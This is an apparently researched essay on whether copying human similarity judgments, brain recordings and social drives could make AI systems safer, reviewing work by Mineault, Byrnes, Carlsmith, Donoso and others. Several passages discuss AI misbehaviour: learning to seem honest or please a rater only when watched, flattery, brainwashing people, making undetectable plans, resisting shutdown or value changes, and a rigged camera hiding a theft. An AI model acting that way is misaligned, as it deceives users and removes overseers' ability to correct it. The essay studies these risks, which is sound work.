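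Matching a teacher's similarities probably can't transfer some dispositions. CKA stays the same if every number in one of the representations changes sign, so matching it doesn't determine which of two opposite things a student pursues. In BIRD, the error on the task determines this, and that error depends on the correct labels. If the task rewarded fraud, a student trained to match an honest teacher's similarities would learn to commit fraud, and would also get better at distinguishing honest from dishonest behavior.

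Pogoncheff and Beyeler warn that a biased or harmful teacher may pass on its faults. The faults most likely to spread this way are in how the teacher groups things. A teacher that represented loan applicants mainly by ethnicity could lead a student to do the same, and the student might then treat two equally reliable borrowers differently. Developers could reduce that risk by choosing a teacher that groups applicants by repayment record. Human-like similarities can therefore matter for fairness even though they don't determine what the system is trying to achieve.

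### Learning from the brain's valuation

A more direct reply is to look for the goal in the parts of the brain that assign value, rather than in the representations. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", which would supplement people's ratings of answers with recordings from regions that respond to reward and value, including the ventral striatum, the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead and eyes.

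He argues that ratings capture only a small part of what people value. Everything a person deliberately does, including rating an answer, comes from her brain activity, but much of that activity never shows in her behavior. Scans might reveal how confident she was, how much effort a choice took or whether she was holding herself back. Some of these signals arise automatically, which would also make them harder to misreport.

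Donoso wants to improve the ratings in Wynn and colleagues' formula rather than the table, and the ratings are the right place to look for a remedy to the objection. But his proposal is theoretical, and the method would need far more brain data than researchers have now. He cites studies in which reward or error signals, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, guided robots as they learned, but he describes the research on higher kinds of valuation as limited. Donoso works for the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies.

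It is also unclear what a system would learn from the signals. Donoso notes that activity in one valuation region changes with a person's current state, and that self-control affects activity in another. A scan before lunch might show that someone on a diet strongly values cake, but her rating of a meal plan could be a better guide to what she endorses. Donoso also acknowledges that scientists can't safely infer a particular mental process from activity in a region, because each region takes part in many processes.

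Marblestone's proposal focuses on the signals from which people learn their values, rather than the values they have now. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to find which innate signals lead an animal to help others. Designers could then build similar signals into an AI that learns continually. Mineault and colleagues include a proposal like this in their roadmap. Marblestone warns that this approach is neither quick nor straightforward, and that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a system much more intelligent than people. Designers would also have to decide which human motives are worth copying.

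Even the right training signal might not be enough. The CoinRun agent was trained on the right reward and still learned the wrong goal. A system trained on a perfect copy of someone's valuation signals could make the same kind of mistake, for example by learning to please her whenever she is watching. Alignment therefore depends on representations and training signals together.

Researchers could test Donoso's idea on flattery, which often earns higher ratings than it deserves. They could train one model on people's ratings, a second on ratings and brain signals, and a third on ratings and the opinions the same people give a week later. If the second model flattered users no less than the third, the brain signals would have had no advantage over asking people again later.

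## Humans as a flawed model for safe AI

The ratings, brain signals and later opinions in that test would all come from people, and people lie, flatter and fight wars. If people can't be relied on to treat one another well, an AI that resembles them more closely might be more dangerous. Mineault and colleagues concede in their roadmap that a simple copy of the human brain would reproduce its faults along with its strengths. The objection makes three claims:

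1. People harm one another, and their judgments are biased.
2. People who gain great power often misuse it.
3. People disagree, so there is no single human mind or set of concepts to copy.

Mineault and colleagues describe humans as biased, noting that people favour those close to them by family, politics, gender or race, and rely on mental shortcuts that others can exploit. Intelligence does not make people safe, since some very intelligent people have also done great harm.

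How many human flaws an AI would pick up depends on what its developers copy. A simulation of a whole brain would have a person's drives as well as her concepts, so it might want revenge or power. A model trained only on people's similarity judgments wouldn't acquire those drives from them, because the judgments contain no aims, but it could still acquire prejudice. Suppose people judge nurses to be more similar to female surgeons than to male surgeons with the same records. A hospital system that used these judgments would predict a female surgeon's performance partly from ratings of nurses, and it might pass her over for a difficult operation without any hostility towards women.

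### The case for a familiar kind of mind

Proponents reply that every other model for general AI is worse or untried. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on brain-inspired AI safety, calls the human brain "our only working example of general intelligence" that is both capable and aligned with human values. People do work together in large groups, make laws and agree on whom to trust, though critics can dispute how well aligned the brain is.

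Mineault and colleagues also discuss three reasons that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 for thinking that detailed simulations of human brains would be a safer route to general AI than the alternatives:

- We have long experience of people, so we could reason about simulated people much as we reason about each other, and they could reason about us.
- The simulations should inherit human motives and values.
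- They would require huge investments in brain scanning, so we could see them coming.

The familiarity argument is stronger if it covers institutions as well as intuitions. Laws and customs developed in response to human weaknesses. Companies require two signatures on large payments because one employee might steal, and judges withdraw from their relatives' cases because people favour their families. A human-like AI would tend to fail in ways that these safeguards already cover.

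Mineault and colleagues add that simulations need only be safer than the other paths to general AI to be an improvement. By that standard, a critic who lists human wars also has to show that a less human system would behave better.

Byrnes, whose theory of the brain's steering subsystem the previous section described, makes a similar argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well, and that if people can't, no approach will help. But this shows only that a good outcome is possible, because some people behave well in some circumstances, and a particular human-like AI might not behave well in new ones.

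### Speed, copies and a lack of equals

Human institutions work partly because people think and act at about the same speed, differ from one another and are rarely much more powerful than everyone else. An AI with a human-like mind might differ in all these respects.

Mineault and colleagues doubt that we could reason about simulations that run much faster than we do. At 1,000 times human speed, a simulated person would live through 250 years during a three-month inquiry into its conduct. Investigators who knew its character well at the start might not recognize it by the end.

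Copying a mind weakens safeguards that depend on people being different. Suppose 5% of employees would approve a fraudulent payment. If two employees decide independently, both will approve it 0.25% of the time. If the two employees are copies of one mind in the same situation, both will approve it close to 5% of the time, or about 20 times as often.

Byrnes imagines a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about whether human-like decency could survive in an AI with power and no equals. He thinks much of that decency comes from what he calls Approval Reward, an innate pleasure when people we like or admire think well of us. The pessimist argues that this produces cooperation only among people who can catch and shame one another. On this view, an AI that wanted admiration and had no equals could brainwash people into adoring it. If it was honest only because it feared exposure, it could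 find plans that were practically impossible to expose.

The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest. Byrnes says he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying someone with an opinion he is sure of. If he feared only disapproval, we would expect annoying someone to bother him more.

In Byrnes's debate between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist argues that unchecked power corrupts people. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through some 30 years in power in Singapore. Lee is weak evidence because, as the optimist admits, his power wasn't absolute. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the system acquires them in the right way. Both sides rely on introspection and anecdote, so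 the question remains open.

Human-like motives are worse for safety in one respect. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. The equivalents for an AI are being shut down and having its values changed, and developers need a faulty AI to accept both.

Carlsmith thinks the most important motives for safety are those that lead an AI to refuse certain actions, such as seizing power, and that these need not be especially human-like. He compares an AI with such motives to an image classifier, which may be fooled by pictures that wouldn't fool a person but still be reliable enough to use. He also argues that human-like values with small flaws could be disastrous if a very powerful system pursued them relentlessly. But he accepts that alien motives would make it harder for people to predict how a system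 will act in new situations, and he thinks relying on them to stop an AI smarter than people from seeking power would be extremely dangerous.

The familiarity argument is therefore strongest for systems that work at roughly human speed, in small numbers, and under people who can stop them. Even for these systems, familiar concepts are more useful than familiar drives, because the concepts help people predict what a system will do without giving it a human reluctance to be corrected.

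### Copying only the useful parts

Mineault and colleagues answer the objection with selective replication, which means copying the brain's useful properties and leaving out its harmful ones. Their examples of useful properties are robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want).

How easily developers could copy useful human traits without the harmful ones depends on the level at which they copy the brain. Mineault and colleagues use three levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level is the problem a brain solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is the cells and connections that carry out those steps. They think it is easiest to choose which traits to copy at the first two levels. For example, a developer can train a network to recognize objects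 by shape, as people do, without making it aggressive. A developer who copied a brain cell by cell would copy the aggression too, and would have to find and remove it afterwards. They hope interpretability tools could help with this but call the idea speculative.

Perception is therefore fairly easy to separate from human flaws, but social abilities are harder. Theory of mind helps a scammer as much as it helps a nurse, so a developer who copies it also has to copy something that makes the system care about people.

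For this reason, Mineault and colleagues also consider working out the brain's reward functions, keeping the useful ones and discarding those behind aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. They give the well-known example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes apart everything, including people, for material. They think an AI with human-like rewards would probably not go so far, partly because many human rewards are homeostatic, meaning they fade as a person gets more of them. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being so once she has drunk enough.

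Some human rewards don't fade like this. Mineault and colleagues note that the reward from food never fades completely, because the body can store fat, and they cite a speculation that the brain processes money the same way as food. An AI with great power would be more likely to pursue something like money than something like water. Developers also can't yet select the rewards behind affection, parental care and other social instincts, because scientists understand them poorly.

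### Sympathy and favouritism

Byrnes has a more specific proposal for which social drives to copy. He describes four, which depend on whether someone sees another person as a friend or an enemy:

| What matters | The other person is a friend | The other person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| What the other person feels | Sympathy Reward: pleasure when the friend is happy, displeasure when the friend suffers | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure when the enemy suffers |
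| What the other person feels about oneself | Approval Reward: pleasure when the friend thinks well of one | Provocation Reward: pleasure in picking a fight |

He would leave out the two drives directed at enemies. Research on empathy gives some evidence that they are distinct. In 2010, Grit Hein, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned football fans while they watched a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could later choose to take some of the pain themselves. Activity in the anterior insula, a region linked to empathy for pain, best predicted whether they would help a fellow supporter. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, best predicted whether they would refuse to help a rival.

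Different regions predicted helping and refusing, which is encouraging for selective replication. But this doesn't show that anyone could remove hostility and leave the rest intact.

Removing hostility from a human-like AI would still leave favouritism. In experiments that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995, participants who were led to feel empathy for one sick child were more likely to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with greater need. An AI with the same tendency might favour whichever patient described their symptoms most movingly.

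A designer would also have to decide who should receive the AI's sympathy. Byrnes worries that an AI might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or might care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed. He suggests directing its sympathy with detectors of human faces and speech. He would have it care about people specifically, and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. Many people would object to that choice, and copying the brain wouldn't settle the disagreement, because people differ over whether to care about the feelings of flies.

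A harder problem is that one drive can produce both good and bad behaviour. Byrnes thinks that an AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because that would cause great pleasure. He relies on Approval Reward to make the AI respect how people want to live. But in people, Approval Reward also leads to status-seeking, and in an AI it could lead to flattery. A developer who removed it to prevent flattery might also remove that respect. Byrnes would keep both drives and balance them, but he doesn't know the right balance.

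### Whose mind to copy

A developer might instead try to copy one exceptionally good person. Mineault and colleagues consider Gandhi and conclude that the choice raises difficult questions about identity and values. A copy of Gandhi also might not behave as he did if it got some physical details wrong or had different experiences, since even identical twins can have very different lives.

Whoever makes the choice may also prefer a mind like their own. Byrnes is drawn to an AI that shares his love of working things out and explaining them honestly, which he puts down mostly to the comfort of familiarity rather than narcissism. He also defends the choice on the grounds that someone who hates being confused may come to take pride in honesty for its own sake, and that this motive could survive without anyone enforcing it.

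Averaging over many people avoids choosing one person as the model, but it can produce concepts that nobody has. In 2004, Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Richard Nisbett reported experiments in which people saw three words, such as "panda", "monkey" and "banana", and chose the two most closely related. Chinese participants were more likely to choose by relationship, pairing the monkey with the banana it eats, and European Americans by category, pairing the two animals. The difference remained when the Chinese participants took the test in English.

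This task is almost the same as the odd-one-out task that researchers use to collect human similarity judgments. Suppose that two equally large groups rate the three pairs as follows:

| Pair | People who group by category | People who group by relationship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey–panda | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Monkey–banana | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Panda–banana | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Pearson correlation between the two groups is only 0.04, but their average has a correlation of 0.72 with each group. A model that matched the average would look fairly human-like when compared with either group. But it would not favor either the panda or the banana as the match for the monkey, a choice both groups find easy.

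Moral judgments also vary between countries. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, people around the world made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Overall, they preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers who found the website, so they didn't represent their countries well. But the results suggest that a system trained on one country's judgments could get the easy cases right elsewhere and still give age the wrong weight.

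The participants in Wynn and colleagues' value-learning experiments were English-speaking internet users in the United States. An agent with human-like similarity judgments may learn people's values faster in other countries too, but American judgments might not be the best ones for learning Chinese participants' ratings. Researchers could test this by using similarity judgments from one country to learn moral ratings from another.

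Brain recordings would probably come from even fewer people. Because the recordings are noisy, Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a small number of people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. One project they cite scanned people watching about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*. A model trained on such data would learn the representations of a few people willing to spend that long in a scanner, and only at one stage of their lives, although what people find rewarding changes as they age.

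A system doesn't have to adopt one set of concepts for everyone. Mineault and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model of behaviour on a group and then adjust it to fit an individual. Rane and colleagues' system went further, inferring Alice's view of the town without adopting it. But a system that understands everyone's concepts still has to decide whose to act on when they conflict. For example, it might know that a patient and her son mean different things by "a dignified death" but have to give their doctor a single recommendation.

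Carlsmith's approach would avoid part of this problem. If an AI only has to follow instructions and refuse dangerous actions, its developers don't have to choose whose values should shape the distant future, though they still have to decide whose instructions it follows.

### What people do and what they would endorse

Similarity ratings, choices and brain recordings show how people think or act at a particular time, but people often disapprove of their own conduct when they reflect on it. In another of Batson and colleagues' experiments, participants who favoured the person they felt empathy for agreed with everyone else that this was less fair. A system trained on their choices would learn to show favouritism, but it would learn that this was unfair if it were trained on their considered opinions instead. The people who thought the female surgeon resembled a nurse might also change their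 minds if they saw the two identical records.

Learning from approval has the same weakness. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants the approval of someone called Hugh. Hugh sometimes approves for reasons other than the AI's honesty, but whenever he approves, he expresses it. Byrnes thinks the AI would more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest. It would then do what pleases Hugh now, even if he would object once he knew the facts.

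Brain data might help a little. Mineault and colleagues hope it could reveal states that don't match a person's behaviour, such as sycophancy or malice. But when the two differ, as they did for the dieter who wanted cake, a scan can't show which one the person would endorse.

Human-like representations can therefore record how people group things, including groupings they would reject on reflection. They can also supply the concepts people use to criticize those groupings. A system with no concept of prejudice couldn't understand the complaint that its decisions were prejudiced. But the system could have the concept and still not know which complaints are right. To know that, it needs people to reflect and report their conclusions, or it has to reason about the question as they would. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats this kind of reasoning as important enough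 to discuss separately from the rest of his work on alignment.

An AI can also change what people endorse. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to follow their norms. It might gradually and unintentionally shift those norms until people accepted a life of drugged bliss, while doing what they endorsed at every step. The optimist replies that an AI that cared about its own conduct would notice the pattern and object to it. Byrnes thinks the problem is possible in practice but not inevitable, because it depends on how much the AI cares about people's pleasure relative to how it treats them.

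## What happens to the approach as AI becomes more capable

An AI that could gradually shift a whole society's norms would be far more capable than the networks in most of the experiments described so far. Whether human-like representations would still be useful in such a system depends partly on what representations capable systems develop when nobody steers them.

Critics can argue that training models to share human concepts adds little if capable models come to share them unaided. They can also argue that if models' concepts diverge from ours as they improve, the divergence may be part of the improvement, and reversing it could make the models perform worse. Developers who compete on performance would then have a reason to drop the training.

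Some cases could fall between the two sides of the dilemma. Capable models might share our concept of a car but not our concept of consent. Their concepts might also drift from ours for no useful reason, because several ways of grouping things serve their training task equally well. Two runs of the robot system that Jadhav studied gave the same movements quite different codes because they started from different random numbers. Where a choice is that arbitrary, developers could pick the human grouping with little loss of performance.

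### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed, holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that very different minds will tend to find them. The idea is that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. Suppose that 300 customers buy things in a shop, which pays the day's takings into a bank. Let X be the full list of purchases, T their total and Y the bank's record. Then

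P(Y | X) = P(Y | T)

Someone who knows only the total can predict the bank's record as well as someone who knows every purchase, so it would make sense for a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network to track the total. On this hypothesis, "tree" and "car" are also summaries that leave out almost all the detail but still let us predict a great deal.

But which summary is useful depends on what a system has to predict. The shop's stock manager needs to know which goods sold, and she can't learn that from the total. A concept such as consent is a useful summary mainly for a system that has to predict people. Language models have to predict people because they learn from what people write, but a system that designs proteins might never need the concept.

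*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms. The main evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they agree more about which items to represent as close together, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. For example, a vision model might place a photograph of a lighthouse near photographs of harbours, and a language model might place the lighthouse's caption near captions about harbours.

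One proposed reason for representations to converge is that fewer of them will work for a system as it takes on more tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can identify cars by the street in the background. If it also has to count wheels and describe what the cat is doing, that shortcut no longer works.

Models could converge with one another without converging on human representations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the representation that models are approaching, then whatever brings models closer to one another, such as greater size, should also bring them closer to brains.

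### How much of the convergence is real

Larger models can score as more similar even when their representations are no more alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes, one of which is width, the number of units in a layer. With centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity measure that Dapello and colleagues used in their monkey study, two unrelated layers score above zero by chance, and this chance score rises as the layers get wider relative to the number of test items.

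The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

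(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the observed score is below τ. Made-up numbers show how a trend can disappear:

| Pair of models | Observed score | Threshold τ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

Gröger and colleagues then reran Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 pictures with text, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a pair's CKA score correlated at 0.86 with its language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

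A different measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, stayed correlated with capability at about 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more on which items are neighbours, but Gröger and colleagues found that they don't agree on the distances, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast between the two measures is hard to interpret, because they differ in what they compare as well as in how far from each item they reach.

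Agreement about neighbours would help a system learn values, but learners that agree about neighbours could still differ in how strongly they disapprove of an act. In the parcel example, one learner gave the new act a similarity of 0.6 to the two known thefts, and the other gave it 0.2. Those thefts could have been the act's nearest neighbours for both learners, if everything else were further away, yet the second learner disapproved of taking the parcel much less strongly.

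Models can also represent a problem similarly but handle it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on reasoning problems and found that their representations were more alike on problems they all failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems they all solved (0.830). The pattern also held on a nearest-neighbour measure and in three of the four kinds of reasoning tested. The models' similarity was 0.875 before they settled on an answer and 0.274 afterwards, which suggests that they represented the question in much the same way but processed it differently. A model and a lawyer might likewise represent a contract similarly and disagree about whether to sign it.

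Convergence also doesn't establish what the shared pattern represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that models represent the same thing, and that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may have to consider how models use their representations in tasks.

### Do better models become more brain-like?

The largest study to support convergence with people is *Alignment between Brains and AI*. It compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models read their captions. Among the language models, resemblance to the brain correlated at 0.89 with the score on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. Among the vision models, it correlated at 0.53 with accuracy at recognizing objects.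 Squaring these correlations shows that performance accounts for about 79% of the variance in resemblance among the language models and 28% among the vision models.

The study also followed some models through training. In the language models, resemblance to the brain levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests had reached only half their final level. The paper suggests that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance. The order of events can't establish that, because something that develops earlier in training may not be required for what develops later.

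Model size is another difficulty. The better language models were often larger, and the study used CKA, the similarity measure whose trend shrank when Gröger and colleagues corrected it. They didn't test brain recordings, so it is unclear how much of the 0.89 correlation would remain after the same correction. The inflation is smaller with more test items, so the study's roughly 25,000 responses from each person should help. The study also compared two models with retrained versions of the same size. A retrained version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did better on the tests than the original and was more brain-like, while a retrained version of Google's gemma-2-9b did worse and was less brain-like. Two cases are weak evidence, but many more comparisons between models of the same size would be a much better test than a correlation across models of every size.

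If the correlation holds up, developers of language models may get brain-like representations without extra effort. But the participants only looked at photographs while being scanned, so the result is weak evidence about concepts such as harm.

Studies of vision disagree on whether more capable networks match brains and human judgments better. Among the 43 networks that Qian and colleagues compared with two macaques, the more accurate ones matched the monkeys' visual cortex less well. Thirteen networks trained on far more pictures did no better, correlating with the monkeys at 0.24, compared with 0.29 for the 43. Qian and colleagues also list earlier studies with mixed results. In one, scores on Brain-Score rose with accuracy and then levelled off. In another, larger models matched human similarity judgments no better than smaller ones, and in a third, more complex models matched human brain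 activity less well.

Mineault and colleagues found no clear trend over time either. They plotted models' scores on nine visual datasets from Brain-Score in order of submission, and the scores had stayed flat for about six years. They suggest that the submitted models may be too similar to one another, that the scores may be too coarse to distinguish good models from better ones, or that the scores may be so noisy that small changes in the scoring reorder the ranking. Models may therefore have stopped getting closer to the brain, or they may still be getting closer without the benchmark detecting it.

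### Why the studies disagree

The studies covered different ranges of models, which may help explain why their results differ. The 594 vision models had between 1.33 million and about a billion parameters, so they included many weak ones. Qian and colleagues' 43 networks had all trained on the same standard collection of photographs. Resemblance could rise steeply among weak models, fall among strong ones, and still give a positive correlation overall. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Alignment between Brains and AI* reports that resemblance was still rising slowly among the best models.

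They also used different recordings. One used fMRI signals from across the human cortex, where each voxel averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. The other used recordings from 100 neurons in each of two monkeys, in regions that support object recognition.

The measures differ too. CKA takes account of every way in which a system's activity varies, while Qian and colleagues looked only at the part that separates one category from another. Suppose that two systems look at many pictures of boats, and that each system gives every picture two numbers. One describes the layout of the scene and has a variance of 9. The other is the cue by which the system tells boats from planes, and it has a variance of 1. If the two systems share one of these numbers and the rest are unrelated, CKA is the square of the shared number's variance divided by the sum of both squares:

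| What the two systems share | CKA | Correlation between their boat-or-plane scores |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | 81/82 = 0.99 | 0 |
| The cue | 1/82 = 0.01 | 1 |

A model could therefore become more like people in how it represents whole scenes but less like them in which features it uses to make decisions. The latter probably matters more for safety. For example, an AI assistant on a hospital ward might represent the bed, the consent form and the patient much as a nurse does, but still conclude from the signature alone that the patient has agreed.

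### When a difference is an advantage

Brian Cheung, who co-wrote the paper on the Platonic hypothesis, doesn't expect models to keep becoming more like brains. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026) uses "misalignment" to mean representations that differ from people's, not bad motives. He pictures human intelligence as a point or small region in a space of possible abilities. While a system is below or near that region, resemblance to people is a useful sign of competence. For example, a robot that walks like a person is probably walking well. Beyond the region, he argues, forcing a system to process information as people do would limit it to what people can do.

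His main example is Move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The probability that a human would have played the move was about 1 in 10,000. It astonished commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win.

Move 37 shows that AlphaGo chose a move few humans would, but not that it had concepts humans lack. Two players can see the same shapes on the board and choose differently because one of them looks further ahead. AlphaGo had also first learned from records of human games, and it played Move 37 even though its own model of human play put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000.

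Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is better evidence for Cheung's view. It learned only by playing against itself, and DeepMind reported in 2017 that it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was a weaker player.

Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can count the points and determine the winner. Cheung wants people to judge AI by whether it achieves the goals they care about, such as cures and discoveries, and not by whether it thinks as they do. That works when people can recognize success. Christiano and colleagues describe a vault where a thief has rigged the camera, so the diamond still appears safe after it has been stolen. Someone also has to specify what counts as a cure, to rule out, for example, a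 drug that removes a patient's pain by keeping her unconscious.

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers who built human knowledge into their programs usually gained at first, but later lost to general methods that could use ever more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A critic could treat similarity training as another attempt to build in human knowledge.

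Sutton's lesson applies less well to values than to skills. A Go program can do without human strategy because the rules of Go define winning. No comparable rules define what Alice wants from her shopping assistant, so the assistant can't do its task without information about her. Similarity judgments are also data that a general method learns from, like the human text that language models train on. Sutton's argument does count against using human data to make a system more capable, if more computing power would make it equally capable. Most of the vision experiments measured this kind of gain in capability.

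### What a human-like version of a superhuman idea would be

An AI can outperform people using only ideas they can follow. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the Dutch word puzzles where all three human judgments were wrong, but a Dutch speaker could presumably understand the solutions. The difficulty arises when a system groups things in a way that people would reject or have never considered.

If, before AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, researchers had asked Go masters which moves were alike, the masters might well have grouped a move like move 37 with beginners' mistakes. If their table gave it a similarity of 0.6 to two mistakes rated −2 and −1, with the other numbers as in the parcel example, a learner would predict −1.2 and avoid a winning move. Professionals have since studied the game closely, and a table collected today might place the move elsewhere, in which case AlphaGo would have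 changed what counts as "human-like."

Researchers could aim to match the judgments people would make after learning the new idea. But to collect those judgments, they would first have to teach people the idea, so the system must already have it in a form people can learn. The judgments would come too late to shape how the system found the idea, though they might help others check it.

A more modest aim is to keep human concepts for the consequences that people care about and let the system use any concepts for the rest. A system that designs drugs might sort molecules by a property that no chemist has named. Its concepts of a patient's death and of a side effect that the patient would refuse to accept would still need to match ours. AlphaGo's estimate of human moves suggests that one system can contain both its own evaluations and a model of people's. This approach would limit the loss of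 capability because the chemistry would not have to fit human categories. It would fail if the system's reasons for choosing a drug were harmful in a way that the listed consequences did not cover.

### What brain data cost

Even if human-like representations remained useful, developers would have to collect enough human data to produce them. Mineault and colleagues compare sources of data by the information they carry per second. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across many languages, and one estimate puts a wide range of other behaviour at no more than 10. For brain recordings, they use the rates at which computers have recovered what a person was perceiving or trying to communicate. Decoding text from fMRI reached 6.95 bits per second, and spelling with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, reached 1.31. Over 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, these rates give:

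| Source | Bits per second | Bits in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | 14 million |
| Other behaviour, at most | 10 | 3.6 million |
| fMRI, text decoding | 6.95 | 2.5 million |
| EEG, spelling | 1.31 | 0.47 million |

Electrodes on or in the brain do better and have decoded speech at 13.33 bits per second, but they require surgery. An EEG system in which people look at flickering symbols has reached 16.86 bits per second, though Mineault and colleagues consider that kind of signal less relevant to training AI. They also warn that such different tasks are hard to compare.

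An hour of fMRI therefore carries about 70% as much information as an hour of fast behavioural testing, and it costs far more because it needs a special room, technicians and coolant for the magnet. If an hour in the scanner costs $500 and an hour of a participant's time at a computer costs $15, the scanner yields about 50 bits per dollar and behavioural testing about 2,400.

This comparison makes the kinds of behaviour that researchers usually collect look more informative than they are. Choosing the odd one out of three pictures gives at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A person who chooses every three seconds makes 120,000 choices in 100 hours, which is 0.19 million bits, about a thirteenth of the total for fMRI. At the same made-up prices, that is still 127 bits per dollar, more than twice the figure for fMRI. Asking people to explain their choices aloud could yield much more.

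Some decoded bits are also more useful than others. When a decoder recovers the words of a story from a listener's brain, most of what it recovers is already in the text, which a developer can get without a brain recording. The recording is useful for what it adds about how the listener understood the story, and the decoding rate doesn't measure that.

### Recordings and computing power

The amount of brain data is growing much more slowly than the computing power that developers use. The Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* reports that the number of neurons researchers can record at once with electrodes has doubled about every 7 years. Mineault and colleagues estimate 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, mostly a method that makes active neurons glow under a microscope. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind leading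 AI models had been growing four to five times a year, which means doubling every five to six months. Over five years, these rates give:

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes (Stevenson Lab) | 7 years | 1.6 times |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes (Mineault and colleagues) | 5.2 years | 1.9 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 8.7 times |
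| Computing power for leading AI models | 6 months | about 1,000 times |

The number of neurons recorded is growing fastest with imaging, but researchers use imaging mainly in animals because it usually involves altering the neurons genetically. Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. Mineault and colleagues find that steady improvements in how well models of the visual system predict neurons' activity require exponentially more data.

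The total stock of recordings is also small. Mineault and colleagues count about 100,000 hours of freely available neural data. At 10 bits per second, that would amount to 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, while the text used to train a large language model runs to many terabytes. Brain data could adjust such a model, but they couldn't supply most of the information it learns in training.

More computing power may also bring gains similar to those from brain data. Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a network that was hard to fool stood in for the brain, and a second network learned from it while sorting simple artificial signals. Under attack, the second network was right 62% of the time if it was trained to match which signals the first network treated as similar, 45% if it wasn't, and 68% if it used ordinary adversarial training. Combining the two methods added at most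 one percentage point to adversarial training alone. Mineault and colleagues estimate that in larger systems, doubling the computing power used for adversarial training would gain about as much. At the growth rate Epoch reports, computing power doubles roughly every six months. In a test on photographs, the gain from copying the first network's activity shrank and then disappeared as the copied activity got noisier, and real brain recordings are noisy.

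### Getting more from less human data

The gap in growth matters less if a small amount of human data can steer a large model. One way is to use a teacher model like Muttenthaler and colleagues', which produced a large set of human-like judgments so that people didn't have to judge every picture. The teacher's mistakes spread along with its judgments, and for a concept such as consent, those mistakes would probably fall on the unusual cases that matter most.

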